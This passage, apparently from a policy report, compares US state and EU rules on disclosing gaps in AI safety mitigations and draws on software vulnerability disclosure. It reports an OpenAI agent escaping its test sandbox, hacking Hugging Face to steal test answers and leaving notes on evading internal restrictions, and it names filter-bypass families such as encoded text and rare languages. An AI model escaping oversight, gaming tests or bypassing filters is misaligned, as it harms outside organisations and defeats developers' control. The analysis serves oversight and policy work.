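The state laws also cover only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The hypothetical biology filter would address a risk of this kind, but a filter meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would not. The EU code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

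### What developers must write about their mitigations

The state laws require a large developer to publish two documents. One is its safety framework, which covers the company's general approach. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" applying mitigations, reviewing whether they are adequate before it deploys a model, and using outsiders to assess how well they work. A developer can meet these requirements by describing its procedures, without reporting any test results.

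The other document is a transparency report, due by the time each new model is deployed. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. They may put this in a system card, so part of what developers used to disclose voluntarily is now compulsory.

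The law does not explicitly require the transparency report to cover how well the mitigations performed. The report would have to summarize a filter's test results if the developer's framework made such tests part of its risk assessment. If the framework never mentioned them, the law would not clearly require any.

The developer of the ten-family filter could therefore write that it had assessed its biological safeguards and judged them adequate, without mentioning that the filter blocked only 60% of requests in three families. If it reported the 98% from the other seven families as the filter's overall block rate, it might break a separate rule against "materially false or misleading" statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. That rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also applies only to statements, so publishing no block rate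 carries less legal risk than publishing the 98% figure.

SB 53 handles timing better because its deadline depends on when the developer makes a model available to third parties, whatever the model is called. Google once released a model as "experimental" and published its model card weeks later. SB 53 makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to claim this exception for a public preview.

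The law is weaker on changes after release. A developer must issue a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer that loosens a filter without changing the model may not have to report anything.

New York's version covers the same topics but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Illinois kept California's wording and also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare one developer's reports over time.

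### How close the EU code comes to a list of gaps

The European Commission's code requires much more detail. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* that describes every safety mitigation, explains how it holds up against attacks such as jailbreaking, and states its limitations. The code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot.

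Several other parts of the Model Report would help a regulator find gaps.

- The signatory compares the risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This is close to the before-and-after reporting that Bowen and colleagues recommended.
- It includes all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.
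- It explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being true.

The requirement to submit all relevant results matters most for the ten-family filter. If the AI Office treated the filter's tests as relevant evaluations, the developer could not submit only the results for the seven families where the filter did well. The random samples would also make it harder for the developer to make a weak result sound reassuring.

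But "limitations" is a loose term, so a signatory could write that its filter "may be less effective against novel or obfuscated inputs", which is true of every filter. The code does not require block rates for each attack family, a common list of attacks, or a statement of what the developer never tested. Whether signatories disclose specific gaps will depend mainly on how often the AI Office sends vague reports back.

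The public sees less, because the code asks signatories to publish a summarised version of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The code also requires signatories to let suitable independent evaluators test their most capable models for free, including the version with the fewest mitigations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

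| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Content on mitigations | How the developer approaches applying them and reviewing their adequacy | The same topics, "in detail" | As in California | Every mitigation, its robustness and its limitations |
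| Main reader | Public | Public | Public | AI Office |
| Routine outside check | None | None | Yearly audit | AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| List of unprevented failures | No | No | No | Partly, as "limitations" |

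### Redactions, audits and fines

All three states let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles the signed log entry in Navaie's disclosure ladder, except that no committee has to approve the redaction.

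These rules restrict only what a developer removes from a required document. None of the laws requires a list of gaps in safety mitigations, so a developer that leaves its gaps out has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. Readers can see where a company has blacked out a block rate, but they will see no sign of one that it never included.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone to check the documents. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and explains the reasons for them. The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

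This would supply the checker that the COMPare audit showed to be necessary. But the auditor's job is to assess compliance, and the law does not require a test of the mitigations themselves. A developer that promised to test its filter "regularly" and did so would pass the audit, whatever the tests found. The developer may also redact the published report and, under the Illinois Act, the copy it gives the state.

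Auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. New York originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90% to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, or 3%.

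A high maximum fine does not guarantee enforcement. The FDA, for example, appears never to have fined anyone over missing trial results. The European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Employees may be the most likely source of information about hidden gaps. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Suppose an engineer knows that a filter fails on encoded text. Leaving the failure out of a system card is not in itself a violation, so to be protected, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the failure posed such a danger.

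### Why enforcing a company's own framework can reward vague wording

The state laws require each large developer to write its own framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The laws do not set a standard for the mitigations themselves.

Suppose the developer of the ten-family filter had promised in its framework to release a model only if its filter blocked at least 95% of requests in every family. With three families at 60%, releasing the model would break the law. If the developer had instead promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk", it could release the same model with the same filter and argue that it had complied, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise.

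The effect resembles a problem with pre-registered plans, where a researcher who lists few outcomes has fewer to leave out when reporting results. But a developer that departs from a precise framework risks a fine as well as the embarrassment a psychologist would risk by departing from a precise plan. The law therefore gives developers a reason to remove the detail that would let outsiders identify a gap.

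A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This is better than allowing silent edits, though the deadline appears to let a developer relax a commitment, release a model and publish the new wording a few weeks later.

Some pressures discourage companies from writing vague or weak frameworks. New York's requirement for detail could eliminate the emptiest language if the state enforces it. A developer that signed the EU code must define measurable tiers of risk in its framework, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, those tiers must be based on what the model can do, so a company could define them precisely and stay vague about how often its filter may fail. Customers and the press may also punish a company that guts its framework. The best-known developers do face this pressure,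 though few customers are likely to compare two versions of a long policy document.

A binding framework still has some value, because before 2026 a developer could break its published promises without breaking any of these state laws. But developers may respond to binding frameworks by promising less.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. This meant that OpenAI considered it capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

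The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

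OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

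Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before releasing the model.

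The group's last argument is the strongest, whichever reading of the framework is correct. OpenAI published its clarification when it already knew that the model had reached the "high" category, so readers cannot easily tell whether the reason for the change was good or merely convenient. The same problem arises when investigators redefine a study's outcome after seeing the data. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the framework six months earlier.

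The public learned about OpenAI's interpretation because OpenAI wrote it down. Outsiders could compare its published framework with its published safety report within days, which they couldn't do for most drug trials before trial registration was introduced. The Midas Project would have had no basis for a complaint against a company that had written a vaguer framework and a shorter report.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Johnston said a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The California attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

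A duty to list gaps would have required OpenAI to state that the safeguards against deception and sabotage were not in place, that it considered them unnecessary because the model was not autonomous enough, and that its evidence on autonomy came from indirect tests. Critics could still have disagreed with the decision, but they would have been arguing about the risk without first having to settle what a sentence in the framework meant.

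### An OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face

A much more serious event followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The test environment was meant to be isolated. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk cyber activity.

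The agent escaped the test environment through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. It then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to its test. It carried out more than 17,000 hostile actions, took over a system on another company's network along the way, and used logins it had found online to get into four other services.

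OpenAI did not know that its agent had escaped. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by itself and told the FBI, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible. This account comes from a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to Altman on 3 August, drawing on OpenAI's statements, Hugging Face's technical report and press coverage.

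The letter also lists warnings that OpenAI had before July, most of which Reuters reported. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. One agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's internal restrictions. People familiar with the company's practices said it often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

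Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed the same month that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. The letter described a review by their offices and threatened action, but it was not a lawsuit.

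The 15 signatory states did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three states whose frontier AI laws are compared here, so the signatories could not invoke any of those laws as their own. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the model, whereas the letter describes an internal test. This difference matters legally because the state laws require transparency reports when a developer deploys a model, and testing does not count as deployment.

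The barriers around the test failed, and so did the monitoring, which did not catch the agent for days. Switching off the classifiers was probably not the mistake, though the letter makes much of their absence. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is without its mitigations has to test it without them, and the EU code expects signatories to do so.

If developers stopped such tests altogether, they would not know what they were about to release. Disclosure rules can have a similar effect in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The attorneys general partly avoided this problem by asking for a pause only until OpenAI could show that its tests were under control.

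### Would a duty to list gaps have applied in time?

A duty that took effect at a model's release would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI had not released the more capable model and so no report on it was due. A list of gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered the safeguards that customers rely on, which were switched off during the test. The relevant mitigations were the isolated environment and the monitoring, which protect outsiders while a company develops a model.

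SB 53 covers some of this. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and cover only assessments the developer chose to make. If OpenAI never assessed what would happen when its monitoring was disconnected, it had no assessment of that to summarise.

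The intrusion may not have been an incident that OpenAI had to report to California. SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* in four ways. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and no account of the intrusion mentions any of these. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw might qualify, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a flaw is not deception.

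The definition also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but surely not the hacking of Hugging Face.

The reporting deadlines would not have helped either. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three periods start when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI learned about the intrusion from the victim. The EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events better, but the Commission could not yet enforce the code in July.

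A duty to list known gaps before starting a dangerous internal test might have worked better. If Reuters' sources were right, people at OpenAI knew that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff had trouble keeping up with the data. An honest list would have included both problems. It could not have revealed the vulnerability that let the agent out, because nothing suggests that OpenAI knew about it.

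A manager who has to sign a statement that nobody may be watching the agent is more likely to ask whether the test should go ahead, although writing the gaps down would not have fixed them. Better monitoring would probably not have prevented the escape, but it might have ended the intrusion within hours. The list would also have needed an entry on whether anyone had tried to break out of the test environment beforehand. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI never confirmed the environment was isolated. If so, the accurate entry would have been "not tested".

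Such a list would probably have to go to a regulator or an auditor, because publishing the weak points of a test environment during a test would be reckless. So Hugging Face could not have read it. Outside companies have no contract with the developer and no way to ask about its tests, so they depend entirely on the regulator or auditor to read the list for them.

### Proposals to change the laws

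In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request to the company's recent failures. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

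These changes are aimed at what went wrong in July. They would require monitoring, but would not necessarily require a developer to disclose how often the monitoring fails. A company could find that its monitors miss one escape in five and still comply without disclosing that figure.

The request also marked a change in OpenAI's position. The company had strongly opposed an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until it was law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has since backed the New York and Illinois laws. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that it also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Those two would do more to reveal gaps than the monitoring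 proposal, because an outside assessor has less reason than the developer does to understate a filter's weaknesses.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, is mainly about how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence. The law leaves companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they know most about their own systems, and gives the government the means to verify their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

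Carnegie's report also treats how detailed frameworks should be as one of the main choices California still has to make. The report may have some influence there, because one of its writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the group has ties to both the state and the companies the law covers.

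From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. The report will therefore not show which developers report well, and nobody could use it to build a ranking like the EU Trials Tracker's.

New York may be the easiest place to require a list of gaps. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could presumably use this power to make developers report block rates by attack family, or state what they had not tested, without a new law. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*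 (2026). A developer would probably publish the same report everywhere, so a New York rule could in practice become the national standard.

Federal policy could undo state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

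### The objection to compelled speech

A US developer could also bring a First Amendment challenge to a duty to list gaps. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's aim and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

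A California transparency law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged this requirement in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take a position on which controversial speech belongs in which category. California later settled and gave up the requirement.

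Sending the reports to a regulator in confidence may not solve the problem. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on the risk that children would come across harmful material on their services. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential.

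Neither case was about AI, and the comparison fits some disclosures better than others. "The filter blocked 252 of 420 requests in rare languages" is a factual statement about a product, while "The remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion, as, arguably, is an assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A developer challenging SB 53 would therefore have a better case against its duty to summarise risk assessments than against a requirement to publish a table of block rates. But the state could reply that the law lets each developer choose its own methods and words, and that few people defend helping someone make a biological weapon.

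A developer could still challenge a requirement to publish a table of block rates as compelled speech. It could argue that a system card is not advertising, so the more lenient test for commercial speech does not apply. It could also argue that a state that chooses the attack families is forcing it to discuss the dangers the state considers important. Courts might be more receptive to these arguments if the required families included contested subjects such as political persuasion.

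A state that wanted its rule to survive a legal challenge would do best to require numerical results, the conditions of each test and a plain statement of what was not tested. It would let the developer or an auditor judge whether the mitigations are adequate. This would lose some useful explanation, but give developers less room to describe a 60% block rate as "robust".

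## Software vulnerability disclosure and the risk of helping attackers

Attackers could read a published table of block rates as easily as customers could. For the ten-family filter, attackers would learn from the table to start with rare languages, encoded text or requests split into steps. How much this helps them depends on what they lose when an attempt fails.

Publishing the table helps an attacker very little if attempts carry no penalty. An attacker who picks a family at random each time gets through on 13.4% of attempts, so needs about 7.5 attempts on average, while one who has read the table needs 2.5. The difference is five requests, which a script could send in seconds.

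But if the developer closes any account after three blocked requests, the attacker who guesses at random gets something through before losing the account 35% of the time, and the one who has read the table does so 78% of the time. Publishing a weakness therefore does most harm when another mitigation, such as account monitoring, limits how many guesses an attacker gets. The real difference is probably smaller, because encoded text and rare languages are well-known tricks that most attackers would try early.

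Software companies have argued about this problem for decades and have mostly settled on a compromise.

### Private report, deadline, fix, publication

The compromise is called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's vendor and sets a date for making it public. The vendor uses the time to write a fix, called a patch. The finder or the vendor then publishes the flaw under an identifier from a public catalogue called CVE, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

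The deadline stops the vendor from putting off a fix indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which passes reports between finders and vendors, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. Since 2025, about a week after each report, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. It gives no technical details then, so outsiders can see that a vendor is running late without learning how to attack the product.

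*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the choice of disclosure deadline. A vendor left to itself typically releases a patch later than is best for society, so a public body can help by shortening the period of secrecy. The case for a short period is stronger when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature, because they can do this only if they are told about the flaw.

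### How much publication speeds up fixes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to measure how long vendors took to release patches. They used a hazard model to estimate the chance that a vendor would release a patch at a given moment if it had not already done so. Publishing a flaw multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half.

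Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. It would have a 36% chance of releasing one within 45 days, and the median wait would be 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the chance of a patch within 45 days would rise to 68%, and the median wait would fall to about 27 days. These daily rates are invented, but *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

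Flaws were not published at random, so the estimate depends on how well the model adjusts for differences between published and secret flaws. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data for 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Both results can be right, because vendors patch severe flaws faster. If finders more often report severe flaws in private, private flaws will be fixed quickly because they are severe. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but the raw curves are a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

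Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that did not come through CERT/CC. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. A body that receives reports of AI gaps would need to do the same for developers, so a regulator would have to do more than set up a mailbox for reports.

### What attackers do after publication

Any extra attacks that disclosure causes must be weighed against the benefit of faster fixes. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks on a flaw spiked when the vendor published it and its patch at the same time, then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks. The spike probably occurred because attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch before many users had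 installed it.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to find flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before publication, and afterward the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had protected these users less than it seemed to, but publication brought in many less skilled attackers. The study found only 18 such flaws and included only those already exploited, so its results provide little evidence about the many flaws that attackers never use.

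A developer that runs its filter on its own servers can update it for every user at once, and attackers cannot take the update apart to see what changed. A vendor whose customers install the filter themselves, or a developer that lets people download its model, is in the same position as an ordinary software company, or a worse one, because it cannot recall old copies.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

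The EU has made part of this system compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

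The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if sharing it would be risky. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules do not require makers to report a known flaw that nobody is exploiting, so the rules work more like incident reporting than a register of known gaps. From December 2027, the Act will also require makers to sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test their products regularly, and publish information about flaws once they have fixed them.

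It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI filters. A filter that customers install is software and probably falls within the Act, but one they use only through a website may not. The Act was also written with break-ins in mind. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who uses their own paid account to persuade a chatbot to explain a toxin has not obviously done that.

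### Where AI gaps differ from software flaws

A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by changing a few lines, but a filter's weakness against encoded text is a matter of degree. If retraining raised the block rate from 60% to 90%, an attacker with five attempts would still succeed at least once 41% of the time, compared with 92% before. The developer could instead reject all encoded text with little effect on most users, but rejecting all rare languages would shut out the people who speak them.

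A deadline is still useful when no full fix exists, because customers can take their own precautions. A business that serves only English speakers could block other languages, and a laboratory could assign someone to check flagged requests. But the deadline no longer ensures that the gap is closed before attackers read about it. For such gaps, the argument for publication depends on how much customers can do, which will vary.

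A gap in an AI mitigation can also affect many companies' products. If one vendor reports that translation into a rare language defeats its filter, attackers will try the same method on its rivals. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes with legal protection for good-faith researchers at every major developer, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies it might affect.

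Their proposals are mainly for outsiders who find flaws and may have nowhere to report them, or may fear losing their accounts if they do. A separate duty would have to cover the gaps that developers find in their own products, though developers could report these to the same centre. Competitors would then get early notice of one another's weaknesses. Makers of software that share a faulty component already accept this, but a filter vendor might worry that a rival's sales staff would hear about a gap before the vendor's own customers did.

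Gaps in AI mitigations are in one respect easier to publish safely than software flaws. A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, and attackers who know which piece have done much of the work of exploiting it. A disclosure that a filter "blocks 60% of requests in encoded text" identifies a category of attack without supplying a prompt that works. But some categories are so narrow that naming them publishes the attack, as when the gap is one particular phrase that switches the filter off.

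### What the public, customers and a regulator would see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of detail that a developer could give outside evaluators about its mitigations.

- *Minimal* detail is a list of the mitigations in place, the types of incident the developer tracks, and known vulnerabilities.
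- *Substantial* detail adds measurements of how well the filters perform, the thresholds at which they act, and how the developer built them.
- *Comprehensive* detail adds direct access to the filters, the prompts used to train and attack the safeguards, and internal measures such as rules on which employees have access.

Known vulnerabilities appear at the lowest level, so even evaluators with very little access should be told about them. The levels are meant for vetted evaluators, however. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked details of filters and ways around them could help attackers, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. They think developers can control most of this risk with measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

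The levels for the ten-family filter could be divided among three audiences as follows. "Customers" here means businesses that build the filter into their own products and have agreed to keep the details confidential. It excludes ordinary users because anyone with a credit card can become one.

| Information | Public | Customers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten families tested, and the types of input left untested | At release | At release | Before release |
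| That three of the ten families fell below the 95% threshold | At release | At release | Before release |
| Which three, with the numbers of prompts tried and blocked | After 45 days | At release | Before release |
| Precautions a customer can take | After 45 days | At release | Before release |
| How the filter works and when it acts | Never | Never | Before release |
| The prompts that got through | Never | Never | On request, in a supervised setting |

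The public would know from the start that the filter had serious weaknesses. A buyer could ask what they were before signing a contract, and a journalist could ask after 45 days why nothing had changed. Most gaps would not need a longer period than that. OpenAI, for example, supplied a repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after SecureBio reported that the model's refusals had failed.

Customers get the three names early because they can act on them, but a secret shared with thousands of businesses will not last, so the 45 days are better seen as a head start for customers. If the weakness were too serious to risk even that, the developer could tell only the regulator or delay the release.

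Some gaps will still be open when the period ends. The default should be to publish them anyway, since the attacker learns only the name of a category and a rough success rate. For a filter against biological weapons, the regulator might reasonably disagree, because a single success could be catastrophic and account monitoring may be what deters guessing. It could then grant an extension with an end date. The registry should show that an extension exists, which the European trial registry apparently does not do. Under the redaction rules in US state laws and Navaie's disclosure ladder, a company is similarly expected to say that it has withheld something.

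### Cryptography and telling a government first

In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Deciding whom to tell about these weaknesses, and how much, was a much harder version of the choice developers face when they find gaps in their own mitigations.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress in private talks that began in the summer. This information stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge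 Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that US, UK and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies backed the move.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the weaknesses existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

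The public therefore learned what to do but not how the attacks work, while some companies learned more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had been briefed but could not give all the details yet. He advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common public-key methods. Tsai (2026) collected these reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

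Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Withholding details only when deployed systems are at risk is a sensible rule that a regulator could write down.

The December findings fit the software model badly in other ways. No single vendor owns the mathematics, so the government took the vendor's place. The fix is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first expected, and many organisations will take longer. A 90-day deadline would have expired long before most of them were safe. Waiting quietly was also risky, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already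 collecting encrypted data to read later, and the fix cannot protect data they have already copied.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should coordinate disclosure with governments and researchers when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography earns trust by surviving open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

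The US government has apparently gone further than she would like. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei was less sure that all three had paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules.

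The NSA is one of the few agencies with the expertise to judge the findings. It is also the country's main code-breaking agency, so it could have its own use for an unfixed weakness. A regulator that receives lists of AI gaps should preferably have no such use for them, or should at least be required to pass them to someone who will get them fixed.

Outsiders also cannot judge how well the arrangement worked, because the companies have not said when they discovered the problem. A month between discovery and warning would look prudent, but a year might not. Rivals might learn something from exact dates about how hard the problem was, which is a fair reason to withhold them for now. A sealed, dated record, opened after the migration, would let someone check the delay later.

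### Incident registries and missing denominators

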